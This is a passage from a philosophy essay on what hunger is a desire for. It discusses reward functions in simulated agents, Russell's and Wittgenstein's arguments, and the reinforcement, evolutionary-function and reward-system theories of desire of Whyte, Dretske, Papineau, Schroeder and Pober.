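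| Mostly doing what it hadn't done lately, plus a little for eating | 408.7 |

The bird that earned reward only for eating did worse than one that earned no reward. It planned as if worms would turn up where it had found them before, so it got stuck. Rewarding it for doing something different kept it moving.

In both worlds the experimenters had stipulated that only eating counted, yet the best reward function also rewarded something else. The extra reward made up for what the agents lacked, which was time in the first world and sight of the worm in the second. Singh and colleagues grant that, in the first world, an agent with enough time and a good enough learning method could find the best behaviour from reward for eating alone. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to want as many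 descendants as possible, but that for anyone with less understanding, caring about eating and sex has evolutionary value. Real animals have short lives and limited understanding, so they belong with the agents that understand less.

So we can't infer much about what a reward function rewards from the fact that natural selection shaped it. Singh and colleagues describe even sex as only a predictor of evolutionary success. The experiments are small, and the researchers chose which features of the world a reward function could respond to, including how recently the bird had last done something. But a small example is enough to show that what a reward function rewards can differ from what natural selection favors.

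### Where reward comes from

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, describe the same gap from the animal's side. In a video game, the program adds points to the score and a learning agent receives them directly. An animal receives no such points from its environment. When it bites an apple, it gets a taste, which is just another sensation, and it has to work out for itself what that taste is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

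They answer that goals come before reward. An animal represents its present state and a desired state, and acts to bring the two together. Reward is a by-product, the amount by which the distance between them has just shrunk. They think routine laboratory practice makes this hard to see. When a thirsty monkey works for juice, each drop closes the distance by about the same amount, so reward looks like a property of the juice. Reward would stop matching the amount of juice as the monkey filled up, but the experimenter has usually ended the session by then.

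They extend the idea to goals such as becoming a lawyer, and some evidence suggests that human brains track distances of this kind. In a study by Juechems and others, people in a scanner stocked a virtual zoo and were paid according to their number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Activity in one region of the frontal cortex tracked the imbalance between the two, and activity in another tracked how much each choice corrected it. But earnings depended on the balance throughout, so the study can't show that imbalance matters apart from its effect on earnings.

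If Juechems and Summerfield are right, both constitutive readings are wrong, because the brain needs a goal before it can compute any reward. Reward would be neither hunger's goal nor what makes food the goal. They admit that this makes their account circular, since reinforcement learning explains an agent's goal by the reward it will bring, and they explain reward by distance to the goal. They avoid the circularity for hunger and thirst by assuming that the set points are innate, but concede that they don't know how to avoid it for a goal like becoming a lawyer. They also allow that some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach, comes from liking alone and serves no set point.

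### Whose goal is it?

An innate set point may still not be the animal's own goal, just as the temperature set on a thermostat is its owner's goal. Hamidi and Deacon argue that modellers derive reward from set points and attribute set points to evolution, but evolution has no aims, so it can't give the animal one. They compare this with an artificial agent whose engineer wrote its reward function, and they call that agent's standard of success borrowed.

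Some accounts base the standard for success on self-maintenance, so that nobody outside the system has to set it. A candle flame uses up what it needs to keep burning, but Deacon's theory of autogenesis describes a simple chemical system that maintains the conditions for its own existence. One reaction produces catalysts, and a by-product of that reaction assembles into a shell that holds them together. When the shell breaks, the reaction restarts and builds another. The system succeeds if it persists and fails if it doesn't. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a related feature of agents with bodies, whose needs become harder to meet when neglected. A starving animal, for example, is worse at foraging.

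This may explain why starvation is bad for an animal regardless of anyone's opinion. But an oak also does badly without water, and it doesn't evaluate outcomes. Hamidi and Deacon say that their minimal kind of agency is necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency. Some philosophers hold that biological function determines what a desire is for, but that requires further argument. For bodily balance to be hunger's success metric, the animal itself has to evaluate outcomes by it.

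In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the learner has access to the state of the body and its surroundings, but it scores outcomes only by *r*, which a different part of the model computes from the deviation. If the goal belongs to the learner, the goal is reward. Balance is a better candidate for the goal of the whole animal, provided the animal contains something that compares its state with a set point. Byrnes doubts that it does in any strict sense. AgRP neurons respond to separate hormones from the empty stomach, the full gut and fat cells, and they affect pain tolerance and heat production as well as eating. Byrnes sees feedback there, but no clear set point or error signal. In a July 2026 note, he points to the older idea of a "settling point", a level at which opposing influences happen to cancel out.

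Keramati and Gutkin can reply that any settling point can be rewritten as the minimum of some function, which we can call *D*. This is mathematically fair, but one can do the same for a lake whose level settles where inflow matches outflow, and the lake isn't trying to reach that level. The equivalence proof doesn't help either, because its algebra works for any quantity in place of bodily deviation. Cohen and Atzil's *A metabolic framework for reward* starts from a different quantity, the balance between the energy an organism spends and the energy it gains.

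Cases in which reward doesn't match the benefit to the body are more informative. If an animal's own standard is energy balance, it should come to value a food less when the food tastes nourishing but supplies no energy. Tan's mice seemed to do this when they switched from sweetener to glucose over two days. But they also came to prefer MDG, which supplies no energy, so the correction came from another sensor that, like taste, can respond when there are no calories. A signal that tracked the calories themselves would correct taste better, and the slow fall in AgRP activity comes closest among the signals described so far. Betley's mice learned to prefer flavours paired with a fall in that activity, although the experimenters produced the fall directly, without any calories.

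## Was whatever ended the hunger the thing that was wanted?

When Betley's group silenced a hungry mouse's AgRP neurons, the mouse's hunger apparently stopped although it hadn't eaten. Bertrand Russell once defended a theory on which hunger's goal is whatever ends the hunger. On that theory, the mouse got what it wanted, which would be an odd conclusion. Later philosophers who asked what state hunger aims at tried to repair the theory by adding reinforcement, the strengthening of whatever an animal did before an outcome, or to replace it with an appeal to evolution.

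### Russell's restless animal

Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, begins with what an observer can see. A hungry animal is restless, goes where it has often found food, sniffs and peers about, and settles down once it has eaten. Russell calls this sequence a behaviour-cycle. The animal's "purpose", which is also what it desires, is the result that ends the cycle, and the observer needn't suppose that the animal is thinking of food. In people an uncomfortable feeling starts the cycle, so Russell describes the basic element in desire as "a push, not a pull".

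For hunger, the argument runs:

1. Hunger sets off a cycle of restless behaviour.
2. Unless something interrupts it, the cycle continues until some result brings it to rest.
3. What the hungry animal wants is whatever brings the cycle to rest.
4. Eating brings the cycle to rest.
5. So the hungry animal wants to eat.

Wittgenstein, a former student of Russell's, objected in section 22 of his *Philosophical Remarks*:

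1. A person wants to eat an apple.
2. Someone punches them in the stomach, which takes away their appetite and ends their search for an apple.
3. What a person wants is whatever brings their search to rest.
4. So the person wanted the punch.

The conclusion is absurd, but the first two premises describe something that could easily happen, so the fault lies in premise 3, Russell's definition, which both arguments use. The punch shows that ending the search isn't enough to make something the object of a desire. It doesn't refute Russell's other premises, and his conclusion that hungry animals want to eat may still be true for some other reason.

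Russell could reply that the punch interrupted the search for an apple rather than completing it. His definition applies only if nothing interrupts the cycle, and he counts death, accidents and the start of a new behaviour-cycle as interruptions. A punch causes pain, which starts a new cycle.

That reply doesn't work for an appetite-suppressing drug. Suppose a hungry person looking through a drawer for food mistakes such a pill for a mint and swallows it. The hunger fades and the person sits down again, with no pain and no new search. Russell could call this an accident, but Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, points out that we can't tell which endings are accidents until we know what would properly complete the cycle, which is what the definition was meant to specify. Baumann thinks Russell could deal with the punch by requiring that the ending be pleasant and that the person's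 own behaviour bring it about, but the pill meets both requirements.

Wittgenstein also objected more generally that a wish for an apple already specifies an apple, whether or not an apple would bring relief. Someone can wish for an apple and find that a pear satisfies them. On Russell's definition, they must have wished for the pear. Baumann therefore distinguishes a desire that ceases, as after the punch, from one that is satisfied, as by the pear, and one that is fulfilled, which takes an apple.

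This second objection is weaker for hunger, which, as Russell says, "requires only food in general". A pear fulfils hunger as well as an apple. Baumann considers limiting Russell's theory to basic drives and finds the result not very interesting, but the limited theory is the one that matters for hunger, and the pill is still a problem for it.

### Four cases without a meal

A normal meal has several effects at once, and different repairs to Russell's theory appeal to different effects. In each case in the table, a hungry person gets something other than a meal, and some of these effects occur without the others. "Reinforces" means that the person becomes more likely to do the same thing when they are next hungry.

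| What the person gets | Ends the hunger? | Reinforces what led to it? | Involves eating? | Supplies energy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A punch in the stomach | Yes | No | No | No |
| An appetite-suppressing pill | Yes | Uncertain | No | No |
| A calorie-free jelly made with sweetener | Not for long | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nutrients dripped into a vein | Uncertain | Probably not | No | Yes |

The entry for the pill is uncertain because Betley's mice learned to prefer flavours paired with the silencing of their AgRP neurons, but wouldn't press a lever to silence them. The entry for the drip is inferred from Holman's rats, which wouldn't work for food delivered only to the stomach. A drip bypasses the gut's glucose sensor as well as the mouth.

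According to Russell's theory, what a hungry person wants is whatever ends the hunger. If a pill ends it, the theory implies that the person wanted the pill. It implies the same about a punch that ends the hunger, if Russell's reply about interruptions fails.

### Whyte: ending the hunger and rewarding the act

In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), Jamie Whyte keeps Russell's condition and adds reinforcement. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states the combined rule formally. A result G is what a desire D is for if and only if:

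- D causes some action A, A causes G, and G makes D go away
- D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. The chocolate ends the desire, and the person is more likely to go to the fridge the next time they want chocolate. A glass of sour milk might end a desire for food just as well, but, as Chandler says, it won't encourage anyone to repeat the experience.

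The rule excludes the punch for the same reason. It also excludes the jelly, as long as the person is still hungry afterwards, and probably the drip. The pill is a harder case, because if the relief makes the person more likely to take it again, Whyte's rule counts it as an object of hunger alongside food. David Papineau calls this kind of problem "disjunctivitis" in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). A theory that identifies a desire's object by its effects ends up with a list, here "food or the pill", when the desire was for only one item on it.

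Whyte might be defended on the grounds that the goal was always to end the hunger, which food and the pill both do. This defence works only if the unpleasant feeling is separate from the hunger, so that ending the feeling can end the hunger. Otherwise it fails, because G has to *cause* the hunger to go away, and the hunger's going away can't cause itself.

Whyte knew that the simple rule could go wrong. For example, imitation cherries might end a desire for real ones, and reinforce the action that got them, in someone who can't tell the difference. He therefore required that the result still end the desire and reinforce the action however much the person's perception improved. This may rule out imitations, but it doesn't rule out the pill, which works chemically and would end the hunger even of someone who knew what it was. Anandi Hattiangadi also objects that the requirement is circular,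 because what counts as an improvement in perception depends on what the person wants. Being able to tell real cherries from fakes counts as an improvement only if the person wanted real ones.

A fully expected lunch raises a different problem, because a temporal-difference learner learns nothing from it. If someone has eaten the same sandwich from the same café every day for ten years, today's sandwich doesn't make them any more likely to go back. The second condition therefore fails, although the sandwich was plainly what they were hungry for. Whyte could say instead that the sandwich *would* reinforce the trip if the person hadn't yet learned to make it. A disposition to learn, rather than any particular episode of learning, would then fix hunger's goal.

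Even with that change, Whyte's account is a weak constitutive reading, because reinforcement helps to constitute the goal only together with the ending of the hunger.

Whyte applies the rule only to "basic" desires. It can't apply to a desire to be cremated, because a dead person's desires can't be reinforced. He tries to use basic desires to fix what a person's beliefs are about, and then use those beliefs to fix the objects of the remaining desires. Chandler argues that the first step requires the objects of *all* the desires a belief could combine with to be fixed already. A belief that the shop is open, for example, can serve hunger or a wish to buy a birthday card. If Chandler is right, Whyte can't build a general theory of desire on drives like hunger, but his account of hunger itself could still be correct.

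### Dretske: making food reinforcing

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) does not require the desire to end. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) describes a pure desire for R, on Dretske's view, as a tendency to form links between internal states and movements. When an animal is in an internal state that indicates something about its surroundings, and a movement it then makes leads to R, that state comes to cause that movement. In Miller and Kessen's maze, the internal state would indicate the junction, the movement would be the turn towards the milk, and R would be milk. The rat's hunger is a desire for milk, or for something milk provides, because it disposes the rat to learn turns that lead to milk.

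On this account, susceptibility to reinforcement constitutes the goal. Because Dretske appeals to a tendency, neither the ten-year sandwich habit nor Papineau's example of salted peanuts counts against his account. Papineau uses that example against theories like Russell's because eating the peanuts seems to strengthen the desire for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske holds that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning, but doesn't offer this as a complete theory of desire. Timothy Schroeder later developed it into one.

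The punch still fails the test, and the drip probably does too. The pill again depends on whether relief is reinforcing, but the jelly now passes. The strongest evidence is that mice came to prefer a calorie-free gel after Chen and colleagues stimulated their AgRP neurons. If stimulating those neurons is a fair stand-in for hunger, then hunger made the gel's flavour or texture reinforcing, and on Dretske's account that flavour or texture is part of what hunger is a desire for.

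Dretske's theory has trouble supporting the reply that the gel only fooled the mice and that they really wanted nourishment. R is a stimulus, and Ludwig objects that a tendency of this sort is sensitive only to what reaches the animal's senses, whatever the more distant cause. If sugar and sweetener affect the tongue in the same way, the tongue contributes the same thing to learning in both cases. The gut can tell them apart, but it responds to MDG, which supplies no energy, as it does to glucose. So Dretske's account suggests that hunger aims at certain tastes and gut stimuli. To show that hunger aims at nourishment, the account needs some way to class the other causes of those stimuli as mistakes.

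An outcome can reinforce a hungry animal's behaviour for reasons other than hunger. Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats, for example, learned a flavour preference without being short of food. To identify what hunger is a desire for by Dretske's method, an experimenter has to measure how much more strongly an outcome reinforces the same animal's behaviour when it is hungry than when it is fed.

Papineau also objects to any theory based on reinforcement. After years of buying chocolate at the corner shop, he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. People can reason about how to get what they want, so evolution had less need to make them attached to the means. But Papineau seems to expect too much of reinforcement, since Whyte and Dretske need only say that he is more likely to go to the shop *when he wants chocolate*. A better example would be someone who already knows from a friend that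 the shop sells chocolate. Their first visit could give them exactly what they wanted without making a second visit any more likely.

### Papineau and Millikan: what hunger evolved to do

Ruth Millikan and Papineau hold that a desire's object is the result that the desire has the biological function of bringing about. On Papineau's historical definition, a thing's function is to do B if it exists now because a past process of selection favoured things of its kind that did B. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Hunger, likewise, exists because it got our ancestors to eat.

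This is the first account to handle the pill properly. Hunger didn't spread by leading our ancestors to appetite suppressants, so the pill isn't hunger's object, even if the relief is pleasant and the person keeps taking the pill. The punch isn't hunger's object either, for the same reason.

For an innate drive, then, evolutionary function constitutes the goal and reinforcement only indicates it. Rewards were useful when they made animals repeat useful acts, so what reinforces a hungry animal is a fair guide to what hunger is for, though it can mislead. This resembles the evidential reading, but here reinforcement is evidence for the scientist studying the animal. A theory of function doesn't imply de Font-Reaulx's claim that reward is evidence for the animal itself.

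Papineau counts learning as a kind of selection, so someone can acquire a desire for ice cream in particular because that desire led to good results in their own life. Reinforcement can then be part of the history that makes ice cream the object of the desire. Papineau could therefore agree that reinforcement helps to constitute the object of a learned desire, such as a taste for pistachio ice cream, but deny that it does so for an innate drive such as hunger.

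If hunger gets its function and object from history, then an exact copy of a hungry person, assembled by lightning in a swamp, would have hunger with no function and no object. The copy would head for the fridge like anyone else, but it would have no ancestors and no past learning. Ludwig raises a similar objection to Dretske, arguing that we would still happily explain someone's actions by their reasons even if that person had existed for only five minutes. Papineau replies in *Is Representation Rife?* that he is making a scientific claim about what desires turn out to be, not analysing the word "desire", and that intuitions about imaginary creatures aren't a good test of such a claim. But anyone who thinks that a creature's goals depend on how it works now will still find it hard to accept that the copy's hunger has no object.

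### Eating, nutrition and survival

The function account doesn't immediately settle the cases of the jelly and the drip, because the answer depends on what hunger's function is. If it is to get us to eat, only the jelly fulfils it, whereas if it is to nourish us, only the drip does. Our ancestors gained nothing from eating that didn't nourish them, and nourishment gave them an evolutionary advantage only if it helped them survive and breed, so selection for eating was also selection for nutrition and for survival.

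Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and their usual example is a frog. Jerry Fodor asked why the brain state that makes a frog snap at a passing fly should represent a *fly*, when any small, dark, moving thing will trigger it. One answer, which Papineau draws from Millikan, is that only flies benefited frogs. But a fly benefited a frog only if it reached the stomach, nutrients then reached the blood, and so on until the frog had offspring. Papineau calls this series a "concertina" of functions, and hunger has a similar series.

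He borrows a solution from Karen Neander. The lungs help get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles go short because the heart is failing, nothing is wrong with the lungs. The lungs themselves are malfunctioning if blood leaves them without oxygen, so their specific function is to oxygenate the blood.

Papineau applies this to the desire for sex, whose peculiar function is sexual activity, since a failure to conceive may be the fault of other organs. Hunger seems to work the same way. If a person with a diseased gut eats plenty and still wastes away, their hunger is working properly and the fault is in their gut. If they were wasting away and felt no urge to eat, their hunger would be at fault. On this test hunger is for eating, so the jelly fulfils it and the drip does not.

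Whether the goal of hunger is eating or nutrition depends on what we count as part of hunger. If hunger is just the activity of the AgRP neurons that makes food more rewarding, its distinctive function is to get the animal to eat. But if hunger also includes the gut sensors that correct the animal's tastes and the slow fall in AgRP activity that depends on calories, nutrition looks like the better answer, because an animal that kept choosing jelly over porridge as it starved would have a faulty hunger.

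Papineau sees this difficulty in the frog. Its visual signal is about flies if it belongs to a fly-catching system, but it could equally belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or getting nutrients, and its content changes with the system. He once thought the content would be definite if the frog snapped less when it was full, because the frog would then have something like a desire. He later gave this up because the object of such a drive would also depend on the choice of system. If he is right, the fact that hunger rises and falls with the body's needs isn't enough to give it a single object.

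Papineau thinks that drives can have definite objects if they combine with information that also serves other drives. A rat that used the same knowledge of a maze to find food when hungry and water when thirsty would have such a system, and people certainly do. But he admits that human desires would also become indeterminate if we treated them as parts of larger systems, and he gets a definite answer only by insisting that the system of beliefs and desires is the one that counts. That is reasonable for the desire for an apple, but less clearly so for hunger, because much of hunger consists of hormones and gut signals that don't interact with beliefs.

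Experiments with sweeteners can't fully settle what hunger's goal is, because they show how hunger works now, not which of its effects made it spread through evolution. The mice's switch from sweetener to glucose is some evidence that selection favoured animals that corrected for missing nutrients. But the gut sensor responsible for the switch may have a different function from hunger.

Theories based on reinforcement face a similar problem, since chewing, swallowing and glucose in the gut all come before the reinforcement, and any of them might be the reinforcer. Experiments help more here, because an experimenter can supply one without the others. Saccharin reinforced hungry rats without calories, and milk in the stomach did so without taste, though Holman's results leave some doubt about the milk finding. If both findings hold, a theory like Dretske's implies that hunger has at least two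 objects.

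## Is wanting food the same as having a brain that treats food as a reward?

Timothy Schroeder turned Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it further ten years later. Their reward theory holds that wanting something for its own sake is having a brain that treats it as a reward. Hunger is a less simple example than one might expect, because Schroeder thinks that a hungry person's desire to eat derives from another desire, for a balanced body, and that this other desire belongs to a part of the brain.

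### The reward theory of desire

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* describes intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but are not themselves those impulses. Someone who intrinsically wants to eat may also want to walk to the kitchen, as a means to eating, and want a particular bowl of porridge, as one way of eating. Arpaly and Schroeder think these further desires come from intrinsic desires combined with beliefs, so their theory covers only the intrinsic ones.

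By their definition, to have an intrinsic desire that P is to constitute P as a reward (quoted in Pober, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, 2024). A reward in this sense doesn't have to be earned. It is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, the kind we mean when we say that a boy learned to speak more in class.

Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. The partner approaches, Juan takes a matching step back, the partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward and Juan wanted it. He probably wanted it as a sign of something else, such as his partner's approval, in which case he intrinsically desires that approval.

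The learning signal makes Juan more likely to step back next time, but it isn't what he wanted, so the theory is a weak constitutive reading. Schroeder defines a desire as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal", in a passage quoted by the pseudonymous blogger Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005) in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*. The desire's object is what the capacity represents, which is approval for Juan and might be eating for a hungry person. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, the learning signal to its light, and representing the rewarding thing to flipping the switch. The bulb is there even when it is off, and likewise a person can want something while asleep.

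Arpaly and Schroeder also deny that the brain's registering of received reward represents how much reward the person is getting. In their view, it determines that amount, so it can't be wrong the way an indicator can.

### Why define desire by learning?

The usual, simpler theory of desire holds that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn (1993) imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The usual theory implies that he wants the radios on, which seems wrong. Under the reward theory, a disposition to act isn't enough for a desire, so if a radio coming on triggers no learning signal in the man, he doesn't want it on.

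Pober mentions a modified version of the man, whose reward system does produce the right signal when he turns on a radio but who is otherwise the same. Pober doesn't pursue the case, but it looks awkward for the reward theory, which has to say that this man wants the radios on. If the first man's behaviour was too empty to count as wanting, it is hard to see why a hidden difference in how his habits form should change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an opposite oddity. On the reward theory, a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days if it could represent them and learn from them in the right way.

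Arpaly and Schroeder can accept these results because they aren't analysing the ordinary concept of desire. They start with the role that people associate with a mental state, which for desire is mainly causing intentional action, and then look for whatever plays that role in the brain. Schroeder calls this method natural kindism. If much the same system plays the role in all humans, or in several species, then desires are states of that system, and scientists can discover the rest of their nature. If quite different systems play it, the concept must be abandoned, at least in science, as Paul Griffiths concluded about emotion.

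Schroeder thinks desire passes this test. He argues that the dopamine system is the common cause of desire's effects on action and pleasure and of some of its effects on thought. Carolyn Morillo had applied the same method to the same system to argue that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder replies that the system causes pleasure but doesn't constitute it, and some evidence supports him. Certain drugs produce pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats deprived of that system still seem to enjoy tastes.

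The argument still has at least two gaps. First, it combines the common-sense idea that rewarding someone means giving them something they want with learning theory's account of what makes an event reinforcing. Together these explain desire only if "reward" means the same thing in both, and a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that it doesn't. An ordinary reward is for something the person has done and changes what they do later through conscious expectations, whereas reinforcement needs no awareness. Second, the dopamine signal is more mixed than the theory suggests. The review cites a finding that 14% of the midbrain's dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal has some prospect of controlling those events.

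An animal might also need its dopamine system to act on a desire without the desire being located in that system. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions rats engineered to have no working dopamine system, which starve unless someone feeds them artificially or stimulates them with caffeine. A reward theorist could say that these rats don't want food. The reviewer thinks the dopamine system may only put desires into action, in which case the rats might want food but be unable to act on that desire. The effect of caffeine gives this suggestion some support, because if a rat with no working dopamine system starts to eat after a stimulant, something else in its brain must be directing it towards food.

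Other philosophers reject the search for a single underlying system. *What desires are, and are not* lists features that together are enough for a typical desire, though none is necessary or sufficient alone. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) holds that to want something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern, whatever the neurology. Either view could allow that the rats want food in some respects and not in others. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the hope of settling what hunger is for by finding the right part of the brain.

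### Schroeder's account of hunger

The reward theory is about standing desires, the kind a person keeps for months or years, but the desire to eat comes and goes with appetite. Schroeder therefore treats hunger as a "fleeting desire", derived from a standing desire to keep the body's energy at its set point. He attributes that standing desire to the hypothalamus, which contains groups of cells that monitor and help regulate blood sugar, salt and other quantities.

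This changes what hunger's goal is under the theory. If P is "the body's energy is at its set point", then the hungry person's brain constitutes restored balance as a reward, and eating is only a way to get it. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that restoring balance may well be what the cells in the hypothalamus are for, but that it's a stretch to say restored balance is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake.

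Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, has a more precise objection:

1. Satisfying a derived desire is not rewarding in the learning sense. Only satisfying the desire it derives from is.
2. According to Schroeder, hunger derives from a desire for bodily balance.
3. So when a hungry animal eats, the return to balance is rewarding and the eating is not.
4. But food is rewarding, even for rats, and blood sugar recovers only after a delay.
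5. So hunger does not derive from a desire for bodily balance.

Matthen uses a version of Schroeder's own test. An underived desire for an outcome is a state that makes the outcome reward the behavior that led to it, so that the subject learns to repeat that behavior when in that state. Suppose someone who is hungry in a strange city wanders down an obscure street and finds something delicious. They will be more likely to go down that street the next time they are hungry there. By this test hunger is an underived desire, and Matthen concludes that it is a desire to eat.

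The experiments with saccharin and calorie-free gel support the fourth premise, since in both the reward came without any energy.

Schroeder could answer the point about delay, because on his theory the *representation* of P drives learning, so learning doesn't have to wait for P itself. If the fast fall in AgRP activity when food appears is how the hypothalamus represents balance as restored, the learning signal can arrive on time, and saccharin rewards a rat by producing a false representation. The estimate in Keramati and Gutkin's model plays a similar part. But this reply also predicts that silencing the AgRP neurons directly should be a good reward, and the evidence from Betley's mice is mixed.

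The first premise is open to question. Matthen says the disagreement is about what "derived" means. In Matthen's sense, a person reaches a derived desire by reasoning from a more general one, and nobody reasons their way to hunger from a wish for steady blood sugar. Schroeder seems to mean only that hunger is the form a more general disposition takes under certain conditions, with or without reasoning. If hunger is derived only in this looser sense, eating might also be rewarding. Patrick Butlin uses the looser sense too, but he concludes that hunger isn't a desire at all, because it acts by changing what the animal finds rewarding.

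A reward theorist could also avoid positing a desire in the hypothalamus by including the state of the body in P. The standing desire would then be to eat when short of food. A person would always have this desire, but it would be active only when they were hungry. This fits the finding that AgRP activity makes food more rewarding, and it keeps eating as the goal. It makes hunger an odd desire, since a person could satisfy it only after running short of food, but the same is true of wanting a drink when thirsty. That is a desire for a drink *if* thirst comes, so it gives nobody a reason to become thirsty.

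### Marge, Homer and Pober's revision

Jeremy Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. On his account, the reward system tracks both the reward the animal is receiving now and the reward it expects next, and comparing them gives the prediction error. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the system's organisation for received reward, which means, roughly, that we want what we will in fact find rewarding. Pober instead identifies desires with its organisation for expected reward, which means, again roughly, that we want what our reward system predicts will be rewarding.

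Pober introduces the difference with two examples. In the first, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them again later. Since frog legs turn out to be a reward for her, the original theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. Pober thinks it more natural to say that she formed the desire after tasting them.

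In Pober's example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Pober gives no numbers, but we can still apply the temporal-difference rule. Suppose that the wrapper has a value of 1 from Homer's childhood, that the adult Homer gets no reward from the bar, and that γ is 1.

| Moment | Expected reward | Reward received | Prediction error |
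|---|---|---|---|
| Homer sees the wrapper | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Homer bites into the bar | Was 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

On the original theory, Homer didn't want the Milky Way, because it wasn't a reward. Pober suggests, on the theory's behalf, that Homer bought it because he wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar still had it. Similarly, Marge may have wanted things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. On this account, Homer didn't get the taste he wanted, and biting into the bar corrected his belief without changing his desire.

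On Pober's version, Homer did want the Milky Way, because his reward system predicted reward from it. He got what he wanted, and it disappointed him. The bite then changed his desire. With a learning rate of 0.5, the wrapper's value falls to 0.5 after the first bar and would fall to 0.25 after a second.

Pober allows that the original theory's explanation in terms of false beliefs is coherent. But it works only if the bar tastes different to Homer now. If it tastes the same and he has stopped liking that taste, then getting the childhood taste would not have rewarded him either. The original theory then needs yet another desire to explain the trip to the shop, while Pober's version does not.

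If Homer was also hungry, the disappointing bar still fed him. On Schroeder's account of hunger, its sugar would help satisfy the desire for balance even though the taste brought no reward. Wanting a Milky Way and being hungry are different states, so a theory could be right about one and wrong about the other.

The two examples also fit a rival to Pober's theory. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. Homer imagined the bar with pleasure and Marge imagined frog legs with disgust, so this theory, which doesn't mention learning, also implies that he wanted the bar and she didn't want the frog legs.

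### Wanting comes before getting

Pober's main argument is about timing and doesn't depend on Marge or Homer. A desire's most typical effect is to make someone pursue its object, which has to happen before they have it. The system for received reward responds only once the reward arrives, while the system for expected reward responds earlier, to cues such as the light in Schultz's experiments. So the brain activity that makes up an active desire must be activity in the system for expected reward. On the light-bulb model, an active desire is just a standing desire that is switched on, so Pober concludes that the standing desire must belong to the same system.

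He therefore defines a desire for something as a disposition to produce a learning signal in response to cues that predict it. On this view, a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds in this way to signs of juice. The expectation must belong to the reward system itself. Homer's watering mouth was a sign of such an expectation, whereas Marge's belief that she would hate frog legs was an intellectual one.

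The last step of the argument seems open to challenge. Arpaly and Schroeder could agree that expectation triggers the action and still say that the desire is a cause of it, because the system learned its expectations from past rewards. A cause doesn't have to be active when its effect occurs. A cook who salted the soup an hour ago is still the reason it tastes salty. Pober's argument shows that an active desire can't be a burst of received reward, but the original theory might give up the claim that active desires are standing desires that have been switched on.

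Experiments on reward signals probably can't show which version is right. Bacharach's mice had a larger dopamine response to chocolate-flavoured pellets once they had tried them. Pober could say that the mice came to want the pellets only after trying them. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the mice had always wanted something with that taste and now knew where to get it. Both sides would agree about what the reward system did but disagree about which part of it to call a desire.

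The revision has a consequence for hunger that Pober doesn't discuss. If a desire for food requires cues that already predict food, a newborn that has never fed may have only an urge to suck and no desire for milk. Its first feed would then be rewarding even though it hadn't wanted milk.

### Addiction and blame

The choice between the two versions matters for moral responsibility. Arpaly and Schroeder think people deserve blame for actions that come from bad or morally indifferent desires. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats their example of a parent who leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. Most of us would condemn this, but perhaps not quite as strongly as if the parent had done it to watch a football match.

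On one account of addiction, addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, so the reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than it delivers. The addict does want the drug, but this prediction error makes the impulse to take it stronger than the desire. On this view, people are to blame only for what comes from their desires, so the addict is less to blame.

A small change to Homer's case shows how such a fault could persist. Suppose a dose brings a reward of 0.2, and the drug's direct effect on dopamine adds 0.8 to the prediction error with each dose. The expectation stops changing only when it reaches 1, because the prediction error is then 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0. The addict's expectation then stays at 1 however often the drug delivers 0.2, whereas Homer's falls with each disappointing bar.

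On Pober's version the excuse fails, because desires consist in expected reward. An addict whose reward system expects too much reward has a very strong desire. Pober doesn't claim that addicts are fully to blame, and he thinks they can probably be excused in other ways. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had made a similar objection without proposing a new theory of desire. On this view, a craving is just what a strong unsatisfied desire feels like, so cravings give no reason to think the desire is weaker than it seems.

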